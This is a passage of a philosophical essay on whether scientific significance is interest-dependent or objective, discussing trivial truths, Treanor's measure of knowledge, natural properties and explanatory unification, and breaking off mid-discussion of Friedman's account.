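# Whether scientific significance depends on human interests or is objective

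## What it means to call a truth or a question significant

Scientific significance is the importance of a truth, a question or a line of research within science. Scientists judge it whenever they choose a problem or decide which proposals to fund, and philosophers disagree about what makes such judgments correct. Some trace significance to human needs and curiosity. Others think that certain truths matter more because of their own features, such as how much they explain, and that they would matter regardless of who was asking.

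In *Regarding scientific significance*, the philosopher Magnus (2008) imagines making a bold conjecture about how many times the letter "e" occurs in the books of a university library, and founding a research program to test it. The result would be true, new and well supported, but most people would feel that the researcher had wasted the time. A careful researcher could also use sound methods to investigate whether there is dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravitational pull. That question has a true answer too, but few people would feel that a physicist who spent a career looking for dark matter and found nothing had wasted the time.

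"Significance" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. Statistical significance measures how surprising the data would be if chance alone had produced them, so a letter count could find a statistically significant difference between two shelves that matters to nobody. Philip Kitcher, whose book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) set off much of the current debate, separates two further senses in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013). The logical positivists of Vienna and Berlin wanted a criterion of "cognitive significance" that would sort meaningful statements from empty ones. The American pragmatists William James and John Dewey cared about significance as importance, which is the sense at issue in the dispute over scientific significance.

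### Truth, evidence and being scientific

Both questions have true answers, so truth cannot be what distinguishes them. Questions themselves are neither true nor false, and one can be more important than another before anyone has answered either. Important questions can also get false answers. How light travels was an important question, but nineteenth-century physicists answered it with one theory after another of the ether, a medium that they thought carried light and that did not exist. James Clerk Maxwell called the ether "the best confirmed entity in natural philosophy", as Kitcher recalls in *The Trouble with Scientism*.

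Strong evidence does not make a truth significant either. *Epistemic Value*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case similar to the library one, in which someone has excellent evidence about how often the letter "y" falls in the seventeenth space of a line in certain sections of the article. Believing what that evidence supports would be rational, but the belief would be trivial. In 1985 the philosopher William Alston described the aim of belief as amassing a large body of beliefs with a favorable ratio of truth to falsity. By 2005 he had limited it to "matters of interest and importance", a much more plausible aim. But beliefs about trivial matters, like the one about the letter "y", can also be rational or irrational, and the narrower aim cannot explain the difference. It identifies which beliefs are worth having, but we need another standard to judge which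 ones the evidence supports.

An inquiry can be insignificant and still be scientific. People easily confuse the two judgments because "science" is partly a term of praise, and a critic who says that something "isn't real science" may have any of several complaints in mind. Karl Popper thought that Marxist history and Freudian psychoanalysis made no claims that observation could refute, and he concluded that they were pseudoscience rather than science. Kitcher complains that defenders of creation science argue badly and botch the methods they claim to use, which makes it dreadful science. The letter counter has neither fault. Magnus criticizes the project as "data fetishism", the careful collection of facts that nobody has reason to collect, and he hears a similar sneer in Ernest Rutherford's quip that all science is either physics or stamp collecting.

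Conversely, a question can be significant even when the work on it is bad. Creationists handle the question of how living things came to exist badly, but it is still one of the largest questions there is.

Together, these complaints lead to a puzzle that the philosopher Jeremy Simon put to Kitcher in 2006. If science aims at significant truth, and significance depends on what a community cares about, then a social revolution could turn a laboratory's experiment into non-science though nothing in the laboratory had changed. Simon found this absurd. It would be if Kitcher had meant to say which activities count as science, but Magnus answers that he did not, and illustrates the point with the history of syphilis. Before anyone had found the bacterium responsible, physicians studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. Once researchers had identified the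 bacterium, the question became trivial, but an epidemiologist who kept tallying cases in the tropics would still have been doing science, perhaps excellent science. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, also reads Kitcher as discussing the relative importance of different parts of science, while taking for granted a rough idea of what science is.

### Practical and epistemic significance

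Physics is useful and letter counts are not, but that does not seem to be the only reason the dark matter question matters. Practical significance is importance for what an answer lets us do, and some research has no other kind. Magnus remarks that techniques for getting the most out of a nuclear warhead are not intrinsically interesting. Armies want the explosive yield, and contractors want the armies to pay them.

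A child staring up at a Tyrannosaurus in a museum, by contrast, wants to know what dinosaurs were like. Dinosaur fossils may help geologists put layers of rock in order, and that may help someone find minerals, but the child isn't thinking about this. What dinosaurs were like has epistemic significance, which is importance for knowing or understanding, apart from use. Kitcher insists on this kind of significance, adding to a discussion of the social effects of research that "comprehending something for its own sake also counts".

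The distinction follows a more general one between instrumental value, which a thing has because it brings about something else of value, and final value, which it has for its own sake. Cash is good only for what it buys, but health is good both for its own sake and because it lets people do other things. Many scientific questions are like health in this respect. Early in the twentieth century, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan studied heredity in fruit flies, though he could have studied human genetics directly. As Kitcher points out, his work eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of today's medical research. So a question can have both kinds of significance, and its practical significance may take decades to appear.

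Even when a truth is significant apart from its uses, its significance may still depend on what someone wants, so the existence of epistemic significance does not settle the dispute. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, compares curiosity to thirst. A drink seems good in its own right to someone who is dehydrated, whatever else it may do for them, and finding out how things stand seems good in the same way to someone who is curious. But the drink has this appeal because the person is thirsty. If epistemic significance works like that, it depends on an interest just as surely as the significance of warhead research does, though the interest is in knowing.

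Hardly anyone denies that practical significance depends on people's aims. What philosophers dispute is the epistemic kind.

### Four senses of "objective"

The dispute is usually put as the question whether significance is "objective", and the word invites people to talk past each other. Philosophers of science apply it to claims, to methods and to scientists themselves. Among the conceptions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* are faithfulness to the facts and freedom from personal bias. Neither helps here, because an unbiased person can count letters with complete faithfulness to the facts. A claim that some question is significant might instead be objective in any of these ways:

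- It is mind-independent if it would hold even if there were no minds.
- It is interest-independent if it does not depend on what anybody needs, wants or is curious about.
- It is agreed if all informed inquirers would accept it.
- It is factual given interests if, once we have said whose interests count and what they are, there is a correct answer that people can get wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the contrast with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we would all be mistaken if we believed otherwise. Its value of $1,000 does seem to depend on us, since it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Yet a person can know what the diamond is worth, or be wrong about it, so a fact that depends on people's attitudes can still be discovered.

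A defender of objective significance needs to show that significance is independent of people's interests, but not that it is independent of minds. Mind-independence is also an unclear notion. Cars depend on minds to design and build them, but a parked car still exists when everyone stops thinking about it. Suppose that the significant truths are those that give the deepest understanding. This account refers to minds, since only minds understand anything, but it could still be interest-independent because it does not refer to what those minds want.

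Agreement is also a poor guide, because people could agree whether or not significance depends on human interests. If every informed person found dinosaurs interesting, the reason might be that dinosaurs are important regardless of who is looking, or it might equally be that humans share a kind of curiosity.

People most often overlook the sense in which significance is a matter of fact once the interests are specified. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defends the idea that moral properties are "objective, though relational". Food is a simple example of something that is both. Grass is food for cows and not for people, so whether it is food depends on the eater, but for any given eater the answer depends on digestion, not opinion. Adding "for whom" to a claim therefore doesn't make it a matter of taste. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in the moral case, someone could believe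 that different duties bind different social castes and also believe that this is simply how the universe is.

If significance depends on interests, a claim that something is significant can likewise be factual given those interests without being independent of them. Gregor Mendel worked out patterns of inheritance by breeding peas, but his results won no recognition until years after his death. Some of his contemporaries wanted to know how offspring come to resemble their parents, and the pea experiments bore directly on that question. On that assumption, the experiments were significant for those contemporaries, who failed to notice and were wrong, by the standard of their own curiosity, to think little of the work. But the experiments would not have been significant if nobody had been interested in heredity or in anything that a knowledge of heredity might serve.

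Kitcher says something similar about explanation. In a passage Brown quotes, he grants that objective explanation goes on in the sciences, but "only against the background of our questions and our interests".

### The two views

On the interest-dependent view, what is significant depends at least in part on the needs, purposes or curiosity of some inquirers. Its best-known defender is Kitcher, who once thought otherwise. Kitcher writes that what makes a question significant depends on characteristics of people, including their aims, their values and how they organize their societies. Facts about the world also matter, since people may care about curing a disease, but their caring does not decide which experiments will lead to a cure. The view denies that any ranking of truths would hold if nobody had any interests. Its defenders disagree about which interests count. Kitcher gives a large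 role to a widely shared curiosity about certain broad questions, while Brown thinks curiosity is too weak a basis for significance and looks to the problems that disrupt practices people already care about.

On the objectivist view, some truths are more significant than others because of features they have regardless of what anyone wants or is curious about. One candidate is explanatory depth, which depends on how much a truth explains and how widely circumstances can vary while the explanation still holds. Another is unification, the derivation of many different facts from few laws or patterns of argument. A third is joint-carving, which means describing the world with categories that match its own divisions rather than arbitrary ones. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout take a position of this kind. They call discovering the truth about the physical or social structure of the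 world intrinsically valuable, and conclude that physicists had reason to look for the Higgs boson whether or not anything practical came of it. Working scientists often talk this way too. The physicist David Goodstein, reviewing Kitcher's book in American Scientist (2002), described long conversations with Richard Feynman about why some researchers keep making important discoveries while others of equal technical skill do not. Feynman decided that they choose important problems, meaning problems whose solutions shed unexpected light on other problems. This definition does not refer to what anybody wants, but it leaves open why the other problems are worth understanding. An objectivist can accept that usefulness contributes to significance, but must deny that usefulness and curiosity together account for all of it.

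The two views disagree about importance, not about truth. Someone who thinks importance depends on human interests can still be a firm realist about truth, holding that the world, and not our opinion of it, makes scientific claims true or false. The library contains a certain number of e's whether or not anyone cares how many. Kitcher deliberately combines realism with the interest-dependent view. According to *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he "vindicates realism and refutes constructivism" (roughly, the idea that scientists make the facts they report) in the first half of his book. Even Goodstein, who rejects Kitcher's account of importance, reports that Kitcher believes in a real world about which science can discover important truths.

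The answer also affects what we can expect from artificial intelligence. If significance depends on people's interests, an AI system that ranks research questions is estimating those interests, and it is unclear how its rankings could be better than people's own. If significance depends on features of the truths themselves, the system might detect significance that people have missed.

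## Trivial truths and the attempt to measure how much of the world is known

If some truths matter more than others whoever is asking, something about those truths must make the difference. The simplest candidate is truth itself. Perhaps a law of physics contains more truth than the number of grains of sand in a patch of desert, as a nugget contains more gold than a speck of dust. Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, think that an argument about trivial truths rules this out. A trivial truth is one that seems not worth knowing for its own sake, like the sand count, and the argument goes like this:

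1. If truth were the only aim of inquiry, two collections of equally many truths would be equally worth having, leaving aside what they cost to get and what we can do with them.
2. Some collections of equally many truths are not equally worth having.
3. So truth is not the only aim of inquiry, and something else matters too.

The first premise seems safe because no truth is truer than another. Philosophers support the second with cases, several of which Nick Treanor (2013) collects in *The Measure of Knowledge*. Alvin Goldman's example is the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas. Ernest Sosa imagines a dentist's waiting room where the only thing left to read is the phone book. Someone who ignores it passes up many easily available truths but doesn't seem to have lost anything. Sosa's other example is a cubic foot of the Sahara, where there are endless facts about how many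 millimeters separate one grain from another. Michael DePaul, whom Treanor (2012) quotes in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, compares two equally large sets of justified true beliefs. One consists of a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it, and the other consists of beliefs about easy sums and passing thoughts. DePaul expects most people to find the first set better, and better as knowledge.

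Differences in effort cannot explain why we value some truths more than others. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, imagines that we can learn either a trivial truth or a fundamental law of science without effort, but not both. If only truth mattered, we would be indifferent, but we prefer the law even when we ignore its uses. Pritchard also points out that making knowledge the aim instead of truth does not help, because we could know a count of grains of sand as securely as the law and would still prefer to know the law.

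The conclusion so far favors neither view of significance. Significance requires something besides truth, which could be human interest or a feature of the truths themselves.

### Interesting truths, and a little value for every truth

One answer, Alston's, is to narrow the aim to matters "of interest or importance to us". Goldman also ties the value of a true belief to interest, and he includes questions that a person would care about if they came up or if she saw what the answer was good for. So someone who has never wondered how stars form can still have an interest in the question.

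This restriction gives the right result for the phone book, but it adopts the interest-dependent view. On this account, the sand count is trivial because we are not curious about it, and it would stop being trivial if we were. Grimm's comparison of curiosity to thirst fits this view. An objectivist could keep Alston's word "importance" and drop "interest" and "to us", but would then have to explain what importance is, which was the original problem.

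Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch hold that every true belief has some value just because it is true. On their view, we skip the phone book because we have limited time and better things to do, not because its truths are worthless. Kvanvig supports this by imagining a world with no unmet practical needs, where learning takes no time or effort. He thinks the ideal knower in that world would know everything, including how many grains of sand there are. Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, makes the thought more precise by comparing a being that knows every truth with one that knows every truth except the pointless ones. The first does seem to come closer to the ideal.

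Wrenn nevertheless thinks that this shows very little, and asks what we ought to give up for pointless truths. Someone who would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* misjudges the value of beauty. But nobody makes a mistake by refusing to endure a ten-minute headache in return for a pointless truth, or even a billion of them. If each had even a little value, a billion should add up to something. Wrenn concludes that truth has at best the smallest possible value in itself, and probably none. Wrenn explains the attraction of omniscience by noting that caring about truth for its own sake is good for us in other ways, and that people often come to treat a reliable means as an end.

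Wrenn's argument depends on a judgment about the headache that a devoted collector of facts might not share. A more serious difficulty for Kvanvig and Lynch is that their reply does not refute the second premise, because every truth could have some value while some truths have much more than others. In Pritchard's choice, learning either truth takes no time or effort, so we cannot explain our preference for the law by saying that we have better things to do than learn the sand count. Treanor likewise observes that Lynch was answering a different argument, which starts from the claim that some truths are not worth knowing at all.

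### Why counting truths fails

The first premise compares numbers of truths, which are hard to determine. Suppose Ana learns one truth, that light travels at a finite speed. A statement of the form "p or q" is true whenever at least one of its parts is true. So Ana can infer that light travels at a finite speed or there is exactly one grain of sand on Mars, that light travels at a finite speed or there are exactly two grains, and so on without end. Ben learns only that his shirt has an even number of threads, but he can infer endlessly many truths from that in the same way. If we measure knowledge by how many truths a person can infer, Ana and Ben know the same amount, and so does everyone who knows anything. The philosopher Marian David calls such additions redundant "garbage", but a simple count includes them.

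The same trouble affects comparisons between whole worlds. Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* discusses a proof by David Vander Laan about possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The proof shows that we can't measure how alike two worlds are by counting the statements that are true in one and false in the other. Suppose Ben's shirt has an even number of threads in the first world but not in the second, and ice floats in both. Then "If ice floats, Ben's shirt has an even number of threads" is true in the first world and false in the second. Any other statement true in both worlds can replace "ice floats", and each one yields a new difference. Since there are infinitely many shared truths, two worlds that differ at all differ on as many statements as any other two, including pairs in which one world contains no matter.

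Treanor shows that counting fails to measure ignorance even if we count only what a person actually believes and leave out what she could infer. Even people who think that we each have finitely many beliefs usually accept that there are infinitely many truths. There are therefore infinitely many truths that Treanor does not know today, and there were infinitely many that he did not know when he was ten. If these infinities are the same size, a count makes him exactly as ignorant as he was then, which he plainly isn't.

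Even a finite count of truths is unreliable, because the number depends on how we word them. Treanor compares the *Encyclopedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about a ruined castle in Dirleton, Scotland. An editor could use "and" to join all the encyclopedia's sentences into one, but the pamphlet would not then contain 37 times as much truth as the encyclopedia.

Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Susan Stebbing hoped to break statements down into the simplest possible facts, which could then be counted. "Francis is a bachelor" means that Francis is adult, male and unmarried, and each of these facts might break down further. Treanor doubts that this process ever ends. The pamphlet describes the castle as made of sandstone, but that description doesn't include everything about what sandstone is.

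Even if there were simplest facts, counting them would not correctly measure how much someone knows. Treanor imagines Smith, who travels the world and learns everything in the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, and Jones, who spends his life in a small windowless room, repeatedly pulling out a crude tape measure and remembering each reading. Jones learns, for example, that the tape read about 43 inches on the 25,234,344th pull. Even if he works fast enough to learn at least as many simple facts as Smith, Smith knows far more, and Jones is ignorant of almost everything.

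One kind of comparison does not need numbers. If Smith knows everything that Jones knows and something else besides, Smith knows more. This hardly ever happens, though. Treanor knows more than he did at ten, but he has forgotten some of what he knew then, so neither set of truths includes the other. A physicist and a sand counter each know things that the other does not. Comparing by inclusion also does not measure how much has been gained, since adding a fact about one grain of sand enlarges a body of knowledge just as adding the theory of evolution does.

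Another suggestion is that significant truths are the ones that lead to further truths, which was roughly Feynman's idea of an important problem. But trivial truths can also lead to many others. Suppose that a surveyor records the exact positions of 1,000 grains of sand. Anyone with the list can work out the distance between any two grains, which gives 499,500 further truths without making the survey any more interesting. To exclude the survey, we would have to say that significant truths lead to further *significant* truths, and then explain what makes those significant. If the answer is that they lead to yet more significant truths, we face a regress that never explains why any truth in the chain is significant. The chain has to end in truths that matter for some other reason, and the two views disagree about what that reason could be.

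### Treanor's reply: some truths contain more truth

Most people who accept the trivial-truths argument conclude that science needs an aim besides truth. Treanor thinks they should instead reject the first premise, because the same number of truths can contain different amounts of truth, just as the same number of coins can be worth different amounts of money.

*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* describes an inquirer choosing between two doors, each with a truth behind it. Behind the first is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the second is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. She would choose the second. If the truths were instead "Affan has a daughter" and "Affan has a daughter and a son", she would again choose the second, but nobody would conclude that she wants something other than truth, because there is more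 truth behind that door.

The obvious objection is that the sentence about Affan's children combines two truths. Treanor replies that the sentences about sand and stars also combine several truths, though less visibly. The sand sentence says that x is a grain of sand, that y is a grain of sand, and that they are a certain distance apart. It arguably also says that x exists and that y exists, and grammar does not settle whether it contains one truth, three or five. Russell noted that "Socrates is dead" contains two claims, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares sentences to swigs of whisky. We can't find out how much whisky was in a bottle by counting the swigs it took to empty it, and sentences vary much more in size than swigs do.

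Without the first premise, a preference for weighty truths no longer counts against the view that truth is the aim. Gold miners prefer nuggets to flakes and rich veins to nuggets, but Treanor points out that this doesn't show they want something other than gold, because the veins are where most of the gold is.

This shows only that critics have not established that the two truths are equal in amount. To show that the law contains more, Treanor needs a measure, and in *The Measure of Knowledge* he first tries the distance between possible worlds. What a person knows rules out some worlds, and the measure is how far the most different remaining world is from the actual one. The closer that world is, the more she knows. Learning that a shirt has an even number of threads hardly reduces this distance, because one thread makes so little difference. Learning that there are electrons reduces it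 a lot, because a world without electrons would be very unlike ours.

This gives the right answer in these cases but fails in others. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so learning a theorem rules nothing out and, by this measure, would add nothing to what we know. If any world with the same microphysics also has the same chemistry, a person who knew every fact of microphysics would apparently gain nothing by learning chemistry. Treanor's deeper complaint is that nobody has a clear account of this distance except in terms of how similar the worlds are.

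Treanor therefore uses similarity directly. Two machines might try to copy an apple. The first produces something that scientists would struggle to tell apart from the original. The second produces something of about the right size and shape, but with pebbly skin and flesh as light as foam. The first copy is better because it is more like the apple. Treanor thinks of knowledge as a copy made in thought, so a person knows more when the world as she represents it is more like the world as it is. Unlike a possible world, a representation can leave things open. A portrait of Genghis Khan can be a better or worse likeness without settling the year of his birth. So someone who knows microphysics can improve her representation of the world by learning chemistry, even though the facts she already knew settled the chemistry.

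Two people who want to know about Edinburgh illustrate the contrast. Charlie knows that it is the capital of Scotland, that it grew up around a castle, and that about half a million people live there. Zachary knows just as many truths, including that Genghis Khan never visited Edinburgh, that it would not fit on the head of a pin, and that it is not the number 5. Anything that fits Charlie's description must be a lot like Edinburgh, but Zachary's description also fits the Andromeda galaxy.

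On this account, a truth's significance depends on how much it tells us about the world. Learning how stars form brings our picture closer to the world than learning the distance between two grains does, so a person who learns it learns more. This holds even if she isn't curious about star formation and nobody has a use for it.

The gold analogy reveals a problem with the account. A ton of gold dust is worth more than a nugget. If amounts of truth add up in the same way, then enough truths about grains of sand should add up to more than a law of physics. A grain-by-grain survey of the Sahara would accurately describe a large piece of the Earth, and a machine that built a replica from it would get a great deal right. Yet most scientists would trade the survey for one new law of physics. Treanor can answer that similarity need not add up grain by grain, and that Jones's millions of tape readings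 leave Jones almost as ignorant as before. But Treanor has no independent way to measure how much the survey and the law each contribute. He relies on our judgment that one person knows more than another, and a defender of the interest-dependent view can say that this judgment reflects what we find interesting.

Pritchard agrees with Treanor that we should not measure success in inquiry by counting true propositions, but proposes a different remedy. He starts with intellectual virtues, such as being observant, which involve a desire for the truth. A person who loves the truth wants "substantive cognitive contact with reality", and so prefers the law to the sand count. This describes good inquirers well but does not explain why the law provides more substantive contact. If it does so because good inquirers prefer it, the explanation is circular. If the law itself makes the difference, we still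 have to answer Treanor's question about what in the world makes some truths larger than others.

### Natural properties and "grue"

Similarity can't be a matter of how many properties two things share. An apple and Mount Everest are both smaller than the Milky Way, distinct from the number 5, distinct from the number 6, and so on forever. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things have "exactly as many properties in common as any other two". We could count only the important properties, but Goodman thought importance shifts with every change of context and interest.

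Treanor (2019), in *Perspectivalism about knowledge and error*, admits that it would be a serious problem if similarity depended on our interests, because on his view how much a person knows would then depend on them too. How much a person knows is usually thought to be a plain fact, even if our interests decide which truths are worth having. Treanor hopes that some properties matter more to similarity because of how the world is. He says it is plausible that nothing would have value in a world without people, but that electrons would still resemble one another there. Philosophers also need a ranking of properties for many other purposes, so he is not inventing one just to explain significance.

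The ranking he has in mind comes from David Lewis, who from the early 1980s made what he called natural properties central to his philosophy. These are the properties that a joint-carving description uses. Sharing them makes things resemble one another, and they give things their causal powers. Lewis thought that there are just enough perfectly natural properties to describe the world completely without repetition, and that other properties are natural to a lesser degree. Charge and mass are good candidates for perfectly natural properties.

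Goodman's "grue" is the standard example of a property that fails the test. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, say January 1, 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and examined before that date, or if it is green and not examined before then.

Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is either grue and examined before 2100 or bleen and not examined before then. To this person, "green" would look artificial because its definition mentions a date, just as "grue" does to English speakers. Such a speaker could describe the color of every leaf and stone without saying anything false. But a leaf picked yesterday and a sapphire that nobody will dig up until 2150 are both grue, and they do not look alike.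 Someone who learns only that there is a grue object under the desk seems to have learned less than someone who learns that there is a green one.

Ted Sider, the best-known defender of this kind of realism after Lewis, holds that inquiry aims at beliefs that are true and also carve at the joints. Sider (2022) explains in *Dasgupta's Detonation* that we represent the world better in natural terms even when the amount of truth we state stays the same. The grue speaker therefore falls short despite believing nothing false. Because Sider gives inquiry this second aim, he can accept the conclusion of the trivial-truths argument. Treanor does not add a second aim, because he thinks naturalness already affects how much truth a belief contains. Both are objectivists, and their views require the world to have joints.

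However, carving at the joints does not alone explain why the sand count is trivial. Distance is a quantity used in physics and about as natural as relations get, so a table of distances between grains of sand carves at the joints fairly well, but it is still not worth compiling. Truths about less natural properties can also matter more. Being a tyrannosaur is much less natural than having a certain electric charge, but what tyrannosaurs were like matters more than the charge of a particular electron on the Moon.

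Sider's fuller statement of the aim avoids the problem raised by the sand example. He says that scientists should look for laws, meaning generalizations that are simple when stated in terms of natural properties, and the table of distances is not a simple generalization. But significance then depends largely on a law's simplicity and reach, as it does in accounts that appeal to unification. Naturalness only ensures that we measure simplicity in the right vocabulary.

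### Dasgupta's objection

Shamik Dasgupta asks why, if the world does have joints, it would be better for theories to match them. In *Realism and the Absence of Value* he calls this "the problem of missing value", and Sider, who disagrees with him, thinks it a profound challenge. Sider reconstructs the objection in three steps. Realists about natural properties must say that theories in natural terms are objectively better, since otherwise it would hardly matter which properties are natural. But that a property is natural is a fact about metaphysics, so they must explain why it has any value for inquiry. And they cannot appeal to what people want or are used to, because the value would then depend on us. Kitcher tests proposed aims of science in a similar way, by asking "What would be so valuable about gaining that?"

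Dasgupta resists each answer by building a distorted copy of it. Suppose we call the grue-like counterparts of natural properties "shmatural", and define "shmvalue" so that shmatural theories have it. If the realist says that natural theories are valuable, a speaker of the other language can say that shmatural theories are shmvaluable, and both will be right. The realist has to explain why we should pursue value rather than shmvalue, without just repeating that value is the valuable one. Giving a property an honorific name is not enough, and Lewis himself had joked, in criticizing other philosophers, that being called "Armstrong" does not give anyone mighty biceps.

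Dasgupta agrees that we should use "green" rather than "grue", but he explains this by facts about human beings, as Goodman did when he said that "green" is the word already entrenched in our practice. He ends up close to Goodman's picture, in which the world is "a structureless mess" and we supply the categories. If Dasgupta is right, objectivists can't use joint-carving as an independent standard of significance.

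One reply, which Sider develops from remarks by Jonathan Schaffer, is that Dasgupta has changed the subject. Perhaps it is part of the meaning of "should" that scientists should look for laws. Someone could invent the word "shmould" and say that scientists shmould look for shmlaws, but that would address a different question. Sider thinks this reply is premature. P. F. Strawson defended learning from experience in the same way, by saying that it is part of what we mean by "reasonable". But there could be people who, each time they see a black raven, grow more confident that the next one will not be black. They could say that this is what *they* mean by "reasonable". If we have no better defense than they do, our standard starts to look arbitrary.

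Sider's own reply begins with what makes a question fail to be objective. Some bars serve a drink made with sour green apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini, and purists object. This dispute does not seem objective, because "martini" would do the same job on either use, and neither use fits the structure of the world better. By contrast, a made-up word, "lithium-minus", applies to all lithium except a single atom on Mars. If that atom is the only lithium on Mars, then "there is lithium on Mars" is true if "lithium" means lithium and false if it means lithium-minus. Nobody would conclude that the presence of lithium on Mars is a matter of choice, since lithium-minus is such an unnatural category. Sider concludes that an alternative meaning threatens objectivity only if the word could still do its job with that meaning and the meaning is at least as natural as ours. He assumes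 that the correct account of "should" refers to natural properties. "Shmould" then refers to shmatural ones, so it is much less natural and threatens objectivity no more than lithium-minus does.

This reply uses naturalness to defend the value of naturalness, and Dasgupta can fairly object that this value is what he doubted. Sider accepts that the reply will not persuade Dasgupta. He compares the dispute to arguments with skeptics about the external world, where it is much easier to remain unconvinced by the skeptic than to convince the skeptic. He thinks realists need only a position that makes sense on their own assumptions. That may be a fair standard for someone who is already a realist, but it gives undecided readers no reason to think that significance is objective.

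*Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023) argues that if realists must explain why natural properties have value, people who reject natural properties must explain why the categories we happen to prefer have any. It adds that some values may need no explanation. These replies would make the two positions more evenly matched, but they would not establish that the value of matching the world's structure is independent of us.

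Sider also suggests, without resting his case on it, that we should look for laws because the search tends to succeed in our world, where many simple generalizations in natural terms are true. This gives laws an advantage over shmlaws, at least if we measure success in natural terms, but not over sand counts, since a careful person counting grains nearly always succeeds too. Sider adds that a fuller account should presumably include something about human limitations and aims. These probably help explain why simplicity matters. Kvanvig remarked that a knower with unlimited powers would have no need to prefer organized theories to lists of facts, so a law may be worth more to us than a list partly because we cannot hold the list in our heads.

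## Explanatory depth and unification as measures of importance

Besides being easier to remember than a list of facts, a law can explain why the facts hold. Newton's laws of motion and gravity explain the tides, the orbits of the planets and the paths of cannonballs, while a count of sand grains explains almost nothing. Perhaps a truth is significant in proportion to what it explains. This is the best case that objectivists have, and it goes like this:

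1. Apart from its uses, science aims at understanding the world.
2. We understand the world by explaining it, so a truth serves this aim better the more it explains.
3. How much a truth explains depends on how things in the world hang together, whatever anyone wants or is curious about.
4. So some truths are more significant than others, whatever anyone wants or is curious about.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the third premise. The Moon's gravity raises the tides whether or not anyone wonders about them. But to rank truths we also need a measure of how much each one explains, and if every workable measure depended on what we care about, the conclusion would not follow.

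### Fewer laws to accept

Because there are endlessly many facts, scientists have to choose among them. Leo Tolstoy thought they should choose the facts that make people morally better, since otherwise they would be following their whims and might as well count ladybugs. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré replied that scientists can instead prefer facts that are likely to recur. He imagined a world with 60 billion equally common chemical elements instead of a few dozen. Nearly every pebble there would consist of some unknown substance, and what we had learned about other pebbles wouldn't help us understand it. In our world a fact about iron applies to a great deal of iron, whereas a count of ladybugs may no longer hold the next day.

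Poincaré's guide also explains why a kind of fact can lose its interest. Once a rule is well established, another case that fits it teaches us little, so scientists start looking for exceptions far away in space or far back in time, where the rule is most likely to fail.

Whether a fact recurs depends on the world and not on us. But Poincaré also measured a fact's importance by how much thought it saves, and saving thought matters only to thinkers with a limited capacity for it. Recurrence alone also does not make a fact important. Every pebble is smaller than the Moon, but this explains nothing about pebbles.

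Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that we have to accept without explanation. One of his examples is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use it to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Friedman thinks that if they could derive nothing else, they would have replaced one brute fact with another and understood no more than before. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law, which describes how fast gases diffuse, and the amounts of heat needed to warm different gases, so one brute fact replaces three. They also yield Kepler's laws of planetary orbits and Galileo's law of falling bodies, which reduces the number of brute facts further.

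On Friedman's account, the basic laws can be as unfamiliar and counterintuitive as those of quantum mechanics, as long as there are few of them. He wanted a notion of explanation that would not change with scientists' tastes. He grants that understanding is psychological, but so is rational belief, he argues, and evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for everyone who has that evidence.

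Anyone could join the three gas laws with "and" and call the result one law. To rule out this trick, Friedman asks whether a law divides into independently acceptable parts, meaning roughly that we could have sufficient grounds for accepting a part without having sufficient grounds for accepting the whole. The combined law divides in this way, because experiments on diffusion can support Graham's law and leave the other two in doubt. Friedman measures a body of laws by the smallest number of indivisible laws that together are equivalent to it. A law explains its consequences if adding it to them reduces this number.

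In 1976 Kitcher found a flaw in the definition. If a law divides into independently acceptable parts, those parts are already among its consequences, so adding the whole law to them doesn't reduce the number of laws we must accept independently. So under the definition, only an indivisible law can explain anything. But physicists often need several laws at once. To derive an orbit, they use the law of gravity and a law about how forces change motion, and we could have grounds to accept either without the other.

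Kitcher nevertheless kept the main idea. In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), he credits Friedman with redirecting his thinking about explanation, but he counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them in. In Newton's pattern, we list some bodies, state the forces between them and derive how they will move. Barra (2000), in *Valores epistêmicos no naturalismo normativo de Philip Kitcher*, recounts how Kitcher used this example. Newton had shown that one pattern could explain many different phenomena, and his successors looked for more laws of force so that it would cover others, perhaps even those of chemistry and optics.

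For Kitcher, the best set of explanations draws the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, as long as the patterns are stringent, meaning that few arguments fit them. Without this condition, one pattern would cover everything: God wants it to be so, whatever God wants is so, and therefore it is so. According to Barra, Kitcher held in these years that truths are significant in science because they help provide unified explanations. He also thought that scientists had always pursued this aim, and that their apparent changes of aim reflected changing beliefs about nature and about what they could achieve.

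### One law against a hundred facts

Friedman offered his count of the independent laws we have to accept as a theory of explanation, but it also ranks truths if we measure a law's importance by how much it reduces the count. Suppose scientists accept 100 regularities about gases, planets and falling bodies, none of which follows from the others, so the count is 100. Then someone discovers an indivisible law from which all 100 follow. The law and the regularities together are equivalent to the law alone, so the count drops to 1 and the law's importance is 99.

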